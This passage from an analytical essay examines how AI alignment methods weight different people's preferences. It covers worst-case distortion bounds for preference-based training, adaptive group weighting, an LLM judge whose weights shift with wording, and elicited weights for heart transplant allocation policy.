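The gain of 4.3 percentage points, or 368 more test cases, seems modest for data that would be expensive to collect from real people, who may also refuse to keep answering until they agree. With simple preferences about length, standard training already ranked most pairs correctly. The benefit could be larger where a minority feels more strongly than the majority, but the experiment did not test this.

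### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz and colleagues calculate how badly a method can do when it uses only anonymous comparisons. They define its *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency, s, which multiplies every difference in utility. If s is 5, someone choosing between answers with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

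If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)), which is about 2.5 when s is 5. At that value, any method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average in the worst case.

To see how a loss of this size can arise, suppose there are a thousand possible answers. One gives a utility of 1 to a tenth of users, who get 0 from all the others. The remaining users get 0 from that answer and 0.044 from each of the others. When s is 5, every comparison between two answers comes out 50:50, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The first answer has an average utility of 0.1 and the others about 0.04, but a developer who sees only the comparison results cannot tell which answer is best.

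Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in most comparisons. Its distortion is about s/2 for large s, which is the best possible. Standard training has a distortion of at least about s, even when nothing keeps the policy close to the reference policy. When training limits the policy's distance from the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with s, or be unbounded if the two answers in each pair aren't sampled independently. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues restates the main bounds unchanged.

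These are worst cases, so they don't show that real assistants lose 60% of the achievable reward. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example would change the averages to 0.6 and 0.54, a ratio of 1.1, and people's choices aren't enough to determine which constants are right. The bounds are therefore most useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions.

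### Weights that people set on purpose

Training on people's preferences thus often produces unequal weights, even when nobody wants them. If Shirali and colleagues mean that weights are rarely unequal in effect, they are wrong about standard training, as their own results help to show. They could still be right that developers rarely choose unequal weights deliberately. A few research projects have done so, but those projects are weak evidence about what large developers do.

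WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, is an early example. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations helped to build models of how they thought the charity should allocate donations, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and they gave the staff the most weight, nearly half of the total. Their main reason was that the staff knew the whole operation, which is Mill's argument from competence applied to judgements about how to run a service.

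In other systems, an algorithm adjusts the weights during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, give more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. At each step, a group's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − h)/0.1),

where h is a running average of the group's past rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group with h = 0.6 therefore gets a weight of 0.88 when the only other group has h = 0.8 and gets 0.12. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the algorithm returns to a plain average. The researchers chose this rule because they thought that plain averaging neglects the worst-served group, while max-min neglects all the others.

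Three small language models were trained to predict how people in different countries, or in different American demographic groups, answer survey questions. A group's reward measured how closely the model's answers matched the group's. With adaptive weights, the worst-served group's result was up to 28% better than with plain averaging. On the international questions, adaptive weights also produced a higher average across groups than training on the average did. Perfect training on the average would have maximised that number, so part of the improvement must come from how the models learn. The result therefore isn't clear evidence against equal weights as a goal.

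The plain average in this study is also unequal by Shirali and colleagues' standard, because it weights countries equally. The study includes both India and Australia, so each Australian counts about fifty times as much as each Indian. As with Ding and colleagues' method, the groups that get priority are not necessarily badly off, although people may have a separate claim to an assistant that understands their views.

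Some developers leave the weights to another language model, which scores the answers during training. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied this for travel plans that must suit several people. They wrote 60 plans for groups of two to eight travellers and rephrased each one in 55 ways without changing its content. A good judge would give every version the same score, but changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers could raise its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

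To find out how much the weights contributed, they asked the judge to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller, and then recalculated the totals with uniform weights and the same satisfaction scores. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance between versions was:

| | Two travellers | Eight travellers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by the judge | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.58 times |
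| Uniform weights | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.20 times |

The judge gave the same traveller different weights depending on the wording, which no principle could justify. That counts against letting a model improvise weights, but not against unequal weights in general, since weights fixed in advance would not change with the wording.

Zheng and colleagues prefer fixed unequal weights to uniform ones. They give more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to satisfy, so that a plan can't score well by satisfying only the others. In their example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Uniform weights give the plan a score of 0.72. The first traveller has the most requirements and gets a weight of 0.67, while the others get 0.09 and 0.24, which lowers the plan's score to 0.55.

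A model trained with these weights scored 7.07 for the group's overall satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for a model trained on the judge's direct scores, and also did better on a measure of fairness. But Zheng and colleagues did not train a model with uniform weights, so the improvement could come from scoring each traveller separately or from keeping the weights fixed, rather than from making them unequal. The rule is also open to abuse, because anyone could increase their weight by adding requirements. And it may give a traveller who is merely fussy as much weight as one who can't climb stairs, since both may have many requirements.

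In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), participants set weights on goals instead of on each other. Each participant answered about 40 questions comparing possible results of a transplant system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each goal. They then combined the participants' utilities, aiming to maximise total welfare, and searched for an allocation policy that scored well on the combined measure. The current American policy achieves 66% of the best score possible with hindsight, and theirs achieves 95%. The comparison favours their policy because they designed it to do well on this measure, but it also shows that the current rules fall far short of what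 the participants wanted.

Combining the participants' answers again requires a common unit. Suppose one participant cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and equity. If each person's weights must add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and equity has 25% of the weight in the average. If the squares of each person's weights must add up to 1 instead, the second participant's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and equity's share rises to 29%. Zilberstein and colleagues use both conventions in different parts of their method and describe them as equivalent, but they are equivalent only for a single person's preferences.

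Even if every participant has an equal say in choosing a policy, that policy may give patients unequal weights. Equity is one of the goals, so participants who care about it can favour patients whom the current system serves badly, though this reduces total survival.
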